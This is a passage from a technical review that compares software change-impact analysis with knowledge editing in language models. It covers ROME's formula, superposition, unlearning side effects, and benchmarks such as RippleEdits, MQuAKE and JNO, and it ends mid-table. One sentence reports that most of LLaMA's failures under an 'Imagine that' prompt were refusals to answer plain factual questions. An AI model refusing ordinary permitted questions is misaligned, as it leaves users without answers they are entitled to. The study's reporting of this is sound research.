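With each added kind of link, the graph predicts more of the failing tests but also flags more tests that pass. In Gson, a data-conversion library, adding inheritance raised the share of complete predictions for changed comparisons from 36% to 93% but lowered precision from 43% to 17%. The average F-measures are lower than the average precision and recall suggest, because predictions with high precision often did not have high recall. The basic graph predicted exactly the right set of tests for only about one change in six.

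Musco and colleagues conclude that the basic graph offers the best balance, though only by a small margin. It had the best F-measure in 18 of the 50 combinations of project and mutation type, and the graph with inheritance beat it in 16. A fourth graph, from the existing tool JavaPDG, did worse, mainly because it lacked many of the changed methods. Its results also show that average precision can make a sparse graph look more accurate than it is. In one case, the JavaPDG graph had a precision of 100% and a recall of 0%, which is possible only if an empty prediction counts as perfectly precise.

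Accuracy depended much more on the program than on the kind of mutation. When the researchers replaced numbers with their absolute values, the basic graph's predictions were exactly right for 3% of the changes in Commons Codec, 19% in Joda-Time and 43% in SonarQube. Within Commons Codec, that figure stayed between 2% and 5% for all the kinds of mutation. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a method that works well on one program will work as well on the next. (The same was true of the language models that Halevy and colleagues edited.)

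The researchers counted only mutations that made at least one test fail. When a change breaks nothing, every test that the graph flags is a false alarm, so precision in everyday use is probably lower. The actual impact set also depends on the quality of the tests, since a wrong value that no test checks goes unnoticed. Some failures had nothing to do with the graph. In Commons IO, a file-handling library, tests running in parallel sometimes failed because they used the same folders.

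The predictions are fast, which partly makes up for their errors. The graphs, apart from JavaPDG's, took at most 11 seconds to build, and each prediction took less than 45 milliseconds. Running all the tests took between 3 seconds and six and a half minutes, depending on the project. An engineer can use the graph to decide which tests to run first and still run the rest later.

### Six predictions for language models

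The software methods suggest six predictions that experiments on language models can check. In a model, the "parts" are the facts and abilities researchers can test with questions. The software evidence supports some of these predictions much better than others.

1. Distance: parts closer to the change are affected more. The support is moderate, and it comes mainly from Oliva, for whom path length was one of the best inputs to a poor predictor. It concerns how likely a part is to change, not how large the effect is. Musco and colleagues treated all distances alike, so their averages do not test this prediction.

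2. Coupling: a degree of connection measured beforehand ranks the parts by how likely the change is to affect them. This has good support. In Hassan's replays, precision rose from 50% to 66% when the tool required a stronger record of changing together. In the tests by Kagdi and colleagues, precision fell as the lists grew longer, whereas a random order would have kept it roughly level. A useful ranking can still miss many affected parts, as Briand and colleagues found.

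3. Combination: several kinds of coupling together predict better than one. The support is good when the kinds find different things, as vocabulary and change history do. It is not automatic, since code structure added almost nothing to Hassan's history rules. Seedat's 2026 trial of text combined with dependencies also favours this prediction, but it was too small to add much.

4. Direction: influence runs one way along a dependency, from a part to whatever relies on it. The logic of a program makes this plausible, but the accuracy studies hardly test it. Musco and colleagues followed calls only towards the callers. Tests call the program and the program does not call its tests, so their design could not compare the two directions. A measure described in JRipples' *Impact Analysis Heuristics*, which belongs to an impact-analysis tool, adds up the calls between two classes in both directions.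 It did particularly well in a survey of such measures, so ignoring direction need not ruin a prediction about what programmers will edit.

5. Coverage: following every dependency misses little but flags too much. The second half has the strongest support of anything here. With the fullest call graph, precision in JGit, a version-control library, was 13%, so about seven in eight flagged tests passed. The first half holds only if the map of dependencies is nearly complete. In Commons Collections, even the fullest graph had a recall of just 53%.

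6. Containment: narrow interfaces between parts limit how far a change spreads. This is one of the oldest principles in software design, and Oliva traces it to work by Larry Constantine and colleagues in the 1960s and 1970s. He also points out how little research had tested it. His own finding that dependent classes change together more often gives it some support. The comparison of Mozilla with a commercial program by Baldwin and colleagues shows how far a change could travel in each, but not how far changes did travel. None of these studies narrowed an interface and measured whether the same change then did less damage.

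## Why does editing one fact in a network change others?

An engineer has to estimate how far a change to a program will spread. For an edit made with ROME, a short calculation from the model's weights gives the first step of the spread exactly. This step is the share of the edit that reaches any other fact in the edited layer, before later layers turn that layer's output into an answer.

### The fraction of an edit that reaches another fact

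The layer's second feed-forward matrix, *W*, turns keys into values. The key *k∗* represents the subject whose fact a researcher wants to edit, and *v∗* is the value that the layer should return for that key after the edit. Meng and colleagues find *k∗* by running the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name and averaging the keys at the last token. They find *v∗* by putting a vector in place of the layer's output and adjusting it until the model gives the new answer. A penalty discourages vectors that also change how the model completes "[subject] is a".

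ROME then needs a matrix that returns *v∗* for *k∗* and disturbs the values for all other keys as little as possible, counted as a sum of squared changes. This problem has an exact solution:

*new W = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ ÷ (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)*

The term *v∗ − Wk∗* is the intended change, the value the layer should return minus the value it returns now. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so *k∗ᵀk* is the inner product of two keys, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *C* is the second-moment matrix of the keys, the sum of *kkᵀ* over all keys. It measures how heavily the model uses each direction in key space. Nobody can list every key, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.

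Multiplying the new matrix by some other key *k* shows what happens to another fact:

*change in the value for k = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)*

When one fact is edited, another fact receives the same change, scaled by a single number. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive this number in *Knowledge in Superposition* and extend the result to long series of edits. The other fact receives the whole edit if the number is 1 and none of it if the number is 0. Null-space editing tries to make the number 0 for other facts.

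In a small example, keys have two entries and the edited key *k∗* is (1,1). If the layer stores one fact with the key (1,0) and one with the key (0,1), *C* is the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and the fraction for (1,0) is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If the layer instead stores four facts with the key (1,0) and one with (0,1), *C* is diag(4,1), so *C⁻¹* divides the first entry of a key by 4. The fraction for (1,0) then falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2.

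| Stored facts | *C* | Fraction reaching (1,0) | Fraction reaching (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with each key | identity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four with (1,0), one with (0,1) | diag(4,1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Facts in frequently used directions are better protected, but at the expense of facts in rarely used ones. In this example the two keys add up to *k∗*, so the two fractions always add up to 1. The four facts in the frequently used direction each receive 20% of the edit, and the single fact in the rarely used direction receives 80%. ROME produces this split because it lowers the sum of the squared changes, which is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8. Giving every fact a fraction of 0.5 would make the sum 1.25.

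The key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the question. In the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in", the model computes DiCaprio's key before it reaches the words "was born in". A question about his birthplace therefore retrieves the same altered value as a question about his citizenship, and the fraction is close to 1 for every fact about him. The model can still recall his birthplace only if *v∗* encodes it in a form that later layers can read. This may partly explain why Halevy and colleagues found such large losses on the birthplaces of people whose citizenship they had edited.

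An edit can also fail to change a related fact that should change, because that fact is stored under a different subject. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" needs a separate edit from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". The two sentences mean the same thing, but one begins with the Space Needle and the other with Seattle, so the model looks them up with different keys.

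### How large the fraction is in real models

Most pairs of subjects overlap little. Meng and colleagues checked this indirectly in GPT-2 XL by asking about other subjects that shared the edited fact's original answer. The model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer in 78% of these prompts before editing and 75% after a ROME edit. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact lowered the figure to 40%. In one example, the edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After edits with two earlier methods, but not with ROME, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist.

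Hu and colleagues calculated the fraction directly for all pairs among 128 subjects, in every layer of 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. In each layer, the values clustered tightly around 0, but a few were much larger. Within a family of models, the larger models had more values near 0. Overlap also tended to be weaker in early layers than in late ones.

The most striking pair in Hu and colleagues' results is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models the fraction between them was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00, so an edit there that changes one man's native language to French does the same to the other. They suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, since both men were native speakers of Russian. A simpler explanation is that the two names end the same way. GPT-J's first feed-forward part receives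 each token before attention has added anything from earlier tokens, so two names that end in the same token have identical keys there, and these two probably both end in the token "ovsky". "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also score 1.00 in GPT-J, and both end in ".1". ROME edits a middle layer, where attention has already mixed in the rest of the name, so these pairs exaggerate the risk from a normal edit.

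Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that overlap matters. They grouped edits to GPT-J by how similar the edited key was to the keys of related facts. With five editing methods, facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were more similar to the edited one. Facts that should have changed were most likely to change correctly at moderate similarity, and a very similar key could make success less likely if the fact needed a different new answer. The formula accounts for both results, because a fact that shares the edited key receives the edit itself and not its consequence. DiCaprio's language, for example, should become Arabic, but the edit pushes the answer towards "Syria". The researchers compared edits that already differed in similarity and did not vary it themselves, so other differences between the groups of related facts may have contributed.

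### The same argument for training

ROME has an exact formula because it changes one matrix once. Fine-tuning and most unlearning methods change many weights in many small steps, but a similar argument applies to each step. Let *g*(A) be the gradient for fact A, the list of numbers that shows how the model's error on A responds to a small increase in each weight. A training step on A moves the weights by −*η* × *g*(A), where *η* is a small step size. To a first approximation, the error on another fact B then changes as follows:

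*change in error on B ≈ −η × (inner product of g(A) and g(B))*

Training on A improves B if the inner product is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. Unlearning A by gradient ascent reverses both effects, so it does the most harm to the facts that training on A would help most.

For a single matrix that maps keys to values, this inner product is the overlap of the two keys multiplied by the overlap of the two errors. A plain gradient step large enough to make the full change for (1,1) also makes half that change for (1,0), as ROME does when *C* is the identity. ROME's use of *C* improves on this step by accounting for the directions that other facts use.

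In a language model, the relation has more parts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following work by Ren and Sutherland, describes the effect on a second prompt as the product of three factors: the error on the training example, the similarity of the two prompts' gradients, and a term that converts raw scores into probabilities. It analyses only the first token of the response, because every later token also depends on the ones before it.

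The approximation holds for one small step, but unlearning takes many. If gradients changed direction quickly during training, inner products calculated at the start would soon be useless. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that as language models are fine-tuned, their gradient similarities change in magnitude but keep nearly the same pattern. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity between two images of handwritten digits also stays fairly stable during training. Inner products calculated beforehand can therefore give some information about the end result. Whether measured gradient similarity predicts real ripple effects is a separate question, covered later.

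Neither form of the argument contains anything like a dependency between functions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, for a single training step, influence between two examples is symmetric. A step on DiCaprio's citizenship affects the model's answer about his language as much as a step of the same size on his language affects its answer about his citizenship, although only the first effect makes sense. ROME's fraction can differ in the two directions. If *C* is the identity matrix, editing the key (1,1) passes half of the change to (1,0), while editing (1,0) passes all of it to (1,1). This difference comes only from the lengths of the keys, not from which fact follows from which.

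### Forgetting and its neighbours

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out what this overlap does when a model unlearns training examples. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained without those examples, and count only the difference as damage, because retraining also changes some answers.

Their first result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number as the inner product of an example *x* and a list of weights. A researcher deletes one example, *x*(f), by running *T* steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. At each step, the error on *x*(f) grows by the factor 1 + 2*η*|*x*(f)|², where |*x*(f)| is the example's length. The error on a retained example *x*(q) also changes at each step, in proportion to its inner product with *x*(f). With a large training set, the expected extra squared error on *x*(q) compared with retraining is approximately:

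*extra loss = (inner product of x(q) and x(f))² × c × σ²*

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the data, and *c* is the same for every retained example:

*c = (((1 + 2η|x(f)|²)ᵀ − 1) ÷ |x(f)|²)², with T as an exponent*

The inner product is squared because the errors on the two examples are almost unrelated. The shift is as likely to reduce an existing error as to increase it, so the first-order effects nearly cancel on average and the squared shift remains. The average error therefore rises as much for an example that points the opposite way from *x*(f) as for one that points the same way.

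If examples have length 1, the step size is 0.05 and there are ten steps, *c* is about 2.5. The loss on a retained example then rises by 0.64*σ*² if its inner product is 0.5, but by only 0.025*σ*² if its inner product is 0.1. Ten more steps multiply both figures by about 13. Gradient ascent thus does most of its damage to the retained examples with the largest inner products, and the damage grows exponentially with the number of steps.

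The second result covers random labelling, an unlearning method that trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels. Dolgova and Stich study it in logistic regression, which also takes an inner product of example and weights but converts it into a probability. They call this inner product the logit. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2 means 88%. They assume a model with at least as many weights as training examples. If one example is deleted and the training does not also shrink the weights, the result is:

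*change in logit for x(q) = change in logit for x(f) × (x(f)ᵀx(q)) ÷ (x(f)ᵀx(f))*

The fraction on the right is ROME's fraction with *C* as the identity. With several deleted examples, the effect depends on the part of *x*(q) that lies in the directions those examples span. Many methods also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. If random labelling with weight decay runs for long enough, every logit goes to 0 and the model can only guess, so more training does not bring it closer to a retrained model.

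Training on the retained data during unlearning repairs only part of the damage, because it corrects the answers for that data but not the weights in directions that only the deleted examples occupy. Suppose the retained example is (1,0), with a correct logit of 2, and the deleted example is (1,1). Retraining on the retained example alone gives the weights (2,0), which still assign the deleted example a logit of 2. Training the deleted example on random labels pulls its logit to 0 instead. The only weights that produce both the correct logit for the retained example and 0 for the deleted one are (2,−2). With these weights, a new example (1,0.5) gets a logit of 1 where retraining would give 2, so its probability falls from 88% to 73%.

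Dolgova and Stich attribute the spread to the labels used as unlearning targets. A model retrained without the deleted examples can still generalise to them from the data it kept, so its answers about them are not random. Training on random labels therefore pushes the model towards behaviour that retraining would never produce, and the resulting error spreads to neighbouring examples.

One test of this used image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experiment, repeated ten times, deleted the digit 9 using either gradient ascent or random labels. With both methods, the closer one of the other nine digits was to the 9 in the model's representation, the further accuracy on that digit fell below a retrained model's.

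Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the training images of couches from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Keeping the other half makes the task harder because the model has to treat some couches as deleted and others as known. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. The goal is to match the first row, not to get the lowest or highest figure. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, and the local teacher is their own method.

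| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Unseen couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning is almost perfect in the first column, but it lost 25 points on retained couches. Those images make up only about 0.5% of the retained set, so even a total loss on them would barely lower the average. Gradient ascent left the model slightly less accurate on the couches it was meant to keep than on those it was meant to forget, because it had weakened the model's recognition of couches in general. When the researchers sorted all images by similarity to the forget set, results on the most similar ones again differed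 most from those of retraining, for both training and test images.

The random-label row fits the theory less well. Those runs evidently included retained images, since they took as long as ordinary fine-tuning on them. In that case, the theory predicts that accuracy should recover on retained couches and suffer on unseen ones. But accuracy on retained couches was 11 points lower than with retraining, and accuracy on unseen couches was the same. The theory describes a linear model trained to convergence, so it may not apply to a deep network trained for 20 passes through the data.

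The local teacher is a more direct test of the explanation about targets. The researchers trained a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set and used its predictions as labels for the deleted couches. Accuracy on those couches ended at 53%, close to the retrained model's 47%. When they trained the teacher on random retained images instead, accuracy ended at 20%, and with the least similar images it ended at 16%. Better targets therefore help only if the teacher learns from similar images. The method still fell short of retraining when the researchers deleted 90% of the couches. Accuracy on the remaining couches was 76%, compared with 99% for retraining and 32% for gradient ascent.

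### More features than dimensions

Making a network forget some couches unsurprisingly affects others, because couches look alike. For overlap between unrelated facts, the usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction.

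Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. The most even arrangement sets the three directions 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an inner product of −0.5. This works well if only one feature is present at a time, because the network reads each feature's value with an inner product and sets negative results to zero, which removes the interference. If all three features are equally present, however, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were present. Superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions, therefore causes little interference when features are rare and seldom occur together, as is the case for most facts about the world.

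That protection keeps the three facts from disturbing one another in normal use, but it does not extend to edits. If the three directions are keys used equally often, *C* is the same in every direction and gives none of them extra protection. An edit to one key then adds −0.5 times the change to each of the other two.

When there are more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared inner products of all pairs, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*) ÷ *m*. When *n* is much larger than *m*, this minimum averages about 1/*m* per pair. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is then about 1/64, or 1.6%. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found roughly this relation in four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.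 They measured the matrix that produces the final token scores, which must fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions. ROME edits different matrices, but Hu and colleagues found a similar trend in the keys themselves.

An overlap of 1.6% will rarely change an answer after one edit, but the effects of many edits can add up. If 1,000 edits of equal size each pass 1.6% of their change to the same fact, in unrelated directions, the total change to that fact is about half the size of a single edit. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. They also report that ROME and MEMIT make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits, which is sooner than the average overlap would suggest. The few pairs with large overlaps probably matter more than the average, and other causes may contribute.

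### Following the connections

The fifth prediction from software, that following every dependency misses little but flags too much, holds in an extreme form in a language model. Every token of every prompt passes through the edited matrix, so an analysis that follows connections flags every fact the model holds. Its recall is therefore 100%, and its precision is the share of all facts that change. If an edit changed 3% of 1,000 tested answers, the precision would be 3% and the F-measure about 6%. By contrast, the fullest call graph in the study by Musco and colleagues missed some failures but ruled out many tests.

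The result also depends on what counts as a change. ROME's fraction is almost never exactly 0, so if the slightest shift in a probability counts, nearly every fact is affected. The prediction's precision is then also close to 100%, but the prediction has no practical use.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) met the same difficulty when they applied program slicing to neural networks in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. They note that almost every neuron in an image classifier affects each output, so an ordinary slice, which follows connections alone, would contain nearly the whole network. Their tool, NNSlicer, instead measures how much each neuron contributes. It records each neuron's average activity over the training data, then measures how far the activity departs from that average for a particular input. Working backwards from the output, it calculates each neuron's contribution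 and keeps only the larger ones. Using these slices, NNSlicer detected all the images that had been altered to fool the classifier, with a precision of 83%. It traces the causes of one output but does not predict the effects of a weight change.

Editing one fact changes others because the network is densely wired, not because it learned its weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, their circuits (the connected parts a model needs for a task) were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many single weights in such models can be explained on their own, whereas one weight in an ordinary model can take part in many circuits and do something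 different in each. Tracing connections from an edit might therefore rule out much of a sparse model as unaffected, although small circuits alone do not show that an edit would stay inside them.

In ordinary models, making a useful prediction requires measuring how strongly two facts overlap. ROME's fraction is one such measure, but it covers only the edited matrix. Later layers can amplify a small change or cancel a large one, and a method such as MEMIT edits several matrices, each with its own keys.

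## When a fact is edited, do its consequences change and unrelated facts stay put?

A programmer who changes the online shop's weight function to return grams must also correct the shipping code, without breaking the login page. Similarly, a knowledge edit should change the facts that follow from the new one and leave unrelated facts alone. Until 2023, researchers mostly tested edits by asking for the new fact in several wordings and checking that facts about other subjects had not changed. A model that named Messi's new team could pass these tests even if it still placed him in his old league.

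### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test the facts closest to the edited one, some of which should change and some of which should not. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then apply six criteria:

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince, because the relation holds both ways |
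| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man under his full name, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

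The first four criteria test wanted propagation, and the last two test for collateral damage.

The researchers took the facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and generated the test questions with rules they wrote for 54 relations. Their abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000. Of those, 2,000 are real changes that were recent at the time, 1,000 are invented changes to randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are invented changes to subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. An invented edit replaces the answer with another of the same type, so France's capital might become London. Each edit has 19 to 27 test questions on average.

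Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. In MEND, a second network turns an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into an edit. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. So if a model gave a wrong answer about the professions of Prince's siblings, the reason could not be that it had never known Carminowe's profession.

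Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, and even these averages make the methods look better than they are. On edits to popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT averaged 50%, with perfect scores on aliases and preservation but only 7% on logical generalization and 24% on relation specificity. Over all three subsets, GPT-2 XL kept only 34% to 39% of the tested facts about the subject's other relations, depending on the method. ROME's formula gives a reason to expect such losses, because all the facts about a subject share nearly the same key.

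Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. ROME's score for logical generalization in GPT-J was 54% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a popular subject has more facts that depend on the edited fact. Larger models did better overall.

The researchers also sorted 200 failures for each combination of method and model. After ROME edits, the model kept its original answer in 20 to 27% of these failures. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or a non-answer such as "unknown". The sample includes facts that should have stayed the same, which cannot fail by keeping the original answer, so the share is higher among facts that should have changed. Still, many edits evidently reached a related fact and changed it to something wrong. An impact analysis that flagged such a fact would have been correct, because it predicts which facts an edit will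 affect, not whether their new values will be right.

A much simpler method did best. It leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the random subjects, LLaMA averaged 83% with this method, compared with 49% with ROME. The method still caused collateral damage, with LLaMA failing 30% of the questions about other relations and GPT-NeoX failing 38%. Overlapping keys cannot explain these failures, because the weights did not change. The prompt itself seems to make models cautious, since 71% of LLaMA's failures with this method were refusals to answer.

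### Questions with several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether edits carry through to their consequences, using questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J could recall each fact separately, and they counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of three wordings of the question.

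Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After ROME edits, it could still recall all the separate facts in 85% of the chains, including the new ones, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. When the prompt encouraged it to write out the steps, accuracy was 39.5% before editing and 19.9% after. Part of the failure therefore comes from the model's existing difficulty in combining facts within a single answer, and the rest comes from the edit.

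*RIPPLECOT* extends the "Imagine that" method with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE rose to 82%. But the default examples came from MQuAKE itself, so the model also learned the form of the test from them. On RippleEdits, the same method scored 48% with GPT-J, no better than ROME.

### Facts that should change and facts that should stay

An average over six criteria doesn't show how well a method meets each of the two demands, so Huang and colleagues measured them separately in June 2026. For each edit they took from RippleEdits, they made one list of related facts that should change and another of related facts that should not. If the edit replaces Biden with Trump as president of the United States, the First Lady should change, but the capital, currency and language should not. The researchers gave each editing method only the edit, then questioned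 GPT-J about both lists. Two of the five methods have not come up yet. PMET refines MEMIT, and GLAME uses an external database of facts to work out what else an edit should affect.

| Method | Facts that should change and did so correctly | Facts that should stay but became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |
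| Average | 63% | 65% |

If anything, the 65% figure understates the damage, because the researchers divided by all the facts on the second list, including any that GPT-J already had wrong before the edit. But most of these facts are about the edited subject, so the figure does not measure damage to the model's knowledge in general. Meng and colleagues found far smaller losses for other subjects.

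These rates can be restated as precision and recall, the measures used in impact analysis. Suppose that the two lists are equally long, and that an engineer predicts that the edit will affect exactly its logical consequences. The prediction has a precision of 63% and a recall of 49%, about the same as picking half of the facts at random (64% and 50%). The engineer's actual scores may be higher, because the 63% leaves out consequences that changed to a wrong answer, but the published rates give no evidence that they are.

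The 63% is also far above ROME's 5.5% for logical generalization on popular subjects in the same model. The figures come from studies with different questions, so neither is a general rate of propagation.

### How closeness affects both

To see why some edits went better than others, Huang and colleagues calculated three measures, which they call structural probes, before editing:

- Key-space coupling is the cosine similarity between the key of the edited fact and the key of a related one.
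- Pre-trained entanglement is the cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients, calculated for the weights of the edited layer. It is high if a small training step on one fact would also help the other.
- Local neighbourhood sensitivity shows how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together. It is 1 divided by their average squared distance from their mean.

They sorted the edits into three equal groups by each probe and compared the results. Damage increased steadily with key closeness, while wanted propagation was highest at moderate closeness. Higher entanglement was associated with more propagation for most methods and was less strongly associated with damage. Tight clustering was the clearest sign of damage and came with no comparable gain in propagation.

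The researchers state that all of these results are correlational. Popularity is one possible confounder, because Cohen and colleagues found that it affects both propagation and preservation, and it could also affect how the keys cluster.

A bound in the same paper explains part of the conflict without relying on correlations. Suppose that one fact must not move at all, and that its key has a cosine similarity of *d* to the edited key *k*. Let *B* be the most by which the weight change may stretch any vector. The value for the edited fact can then change by at most:

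*largest change = B × |k| × √(1 − d²)*

A key with a similarity of 0.5 to *k* leaves 87% as much room for change as a key at right angles to *k*. A similarity of 0.9 leaves 44%, and 0.99 leaves 14%. If the keys point the same way, no change is possible. DiCaprio's citizenship and birthplace have nearly identical keys, so they are close to this case.

### Editing a fact together with its neighbours

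The method that Huang and colleagues propose, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the edit and its consequences together. It first lists the consequences, using logical rules such as "the First Lady is the president's spouse", and the facts to preserve. It then looks for a new value *v*(i) for the edited fact and for each consequence, choosing all of them at once to minimise:

*sum of −log P(new answer i) + α × sum of (1 + d(i))|v(i) − Wk(i)|² + β × sum of s(ij)|v(i) − v(j)|²*

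The first term favors values that make the model give the new answers. The second keeps each value near its current one, more strictly when *d*(i), the key's highest similarity to any preserved key, is large. The third pulls together the values of facts with similar keys, because a matrix needs large weights to map nearly equal keys to very different values. The weight *s*(ij) grows as two keys get more similar, and *α* and *β* set the balance among the terms.

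Before JNO changes any weights, a gate checks the plan. It rejects the edit if the planned value gives the new fact a probability below about 25% per token, or if more than one consequence fails the same check. The gate does not check the preserved facts, so a "risky" edit is one whose new answers the method could not reconcile. With Llama 3, it rejected 31 of 839 edits. The rate was about 7% for edits to a person's place of death or sex, compared with 3% for most other relations.

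In the main test, each method applied the 839 edits to the same copy of Llama 3 in batches of ten, so damage could build up. Every method received the same lists of related facts. SAKE, the strongest rival on several measures, leaves the model's weights alone and alters its internal vectors while the model runs.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical consequences | Two-step questions | Aliases | Other relations kept | Other valid answers kept |
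|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 54% | 37% | 58% | 36% | 36% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 61% | 43% | 63% | 56% | 41% |
| SAKE | 99% | 63% | 49% | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| JNO without the gate | 99% | 66% | 53% | 68% | 67% | 57% |
| JNO | 96% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 72% | 64% |

JNO improved on both demands with slightly fewer successful edits, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the questions about other relations. Rejecting 4% of the edits raised the remaining scores by about six points. This is more than those edits could account for directly, probably because a bad edit stays in the model and can spoil later ones. Other methods also improved when the researchers added a gate to reject edits, but they still scored lower than JNO.

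When the researchers removed the second term of the formula, the score for keeping other relations fell from 72% to 56%. Removing the third term instead lowered each of the three propagation measures by about 11 points. These results are better evidence than the probes because the researchers changed the method and observed the effect. But removing the second term doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because that term provides all the restraint on the size of a change, not only the extra restraint for keys near preserved facts.

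JNO edits each consequence on its list, much as a programmer corrects every caller of a changed function, rather than making consequences follow automatically from an edit. A consequence that the rules miss may therefore not change. The results also depend on the quality of the lists. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30% of the listed facts with facts from other edits, the score for logical consequences fell from 72% to 65%.

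### Facts with no visible connection

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not check whether editing the capital of France alters the population of Poland. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* describes a wider search that covered about 30,000 linked facts in GPT-2 XL. The researchers measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about a text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

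After 200 MEMIT edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity rose by an average of 1.08 for facts one link from an edited fact in the database and 4.05 for facts with no path to one. When the researchers instead linked facts for which the model had similar internal vectors, perplexity rose by 1.54 for the nearest facts and 0.86 for unconnected ones. Across all the methods and numbers of edits, they found no consistent relation between damage and distance in the database.

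This is a reason not to predict which facts an edit will change from a diagram of how facts relate in the world. The evidence comes from only one small model from 2019, and the size of the problem is unclear. According to the paper's introduction, 16.51% of unrelated facts were severely affected with the best existing method, but according to its results section, only a few facts change significantly after a single edit.

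The researchers also tried to repair the damage by editing the worst-affected facts back to their old values. Restoring five facts helped considerably, but restoring ten gave slightly worse overall results than restoring five. They attribute this to the complications of making many edits. Similarly, fixing one bug in software can introduce another.

### Was the fact ever replaced?

All of these tests assume that an edited model has learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) disputes this and compares editing to an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes a network give a chosen answer. Such attacks usually succeed through changes that mean nothing to a person. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen answer, and its objective includes examples of when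 to give that answer but none of when not to. It may therefore find a similar shortcut, such as a bare association between a name and a word.

Their main test uses the word "not". One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers worded such edits with either "is" or "is not", then gave the model a prompt to complete that also used either "is" or "is not". The table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3, after MEMIT edits, produced the edit's target word, here "English". That word is the wrong answer if only one of the two sentences, the edit or the prompt, contains "not".

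| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
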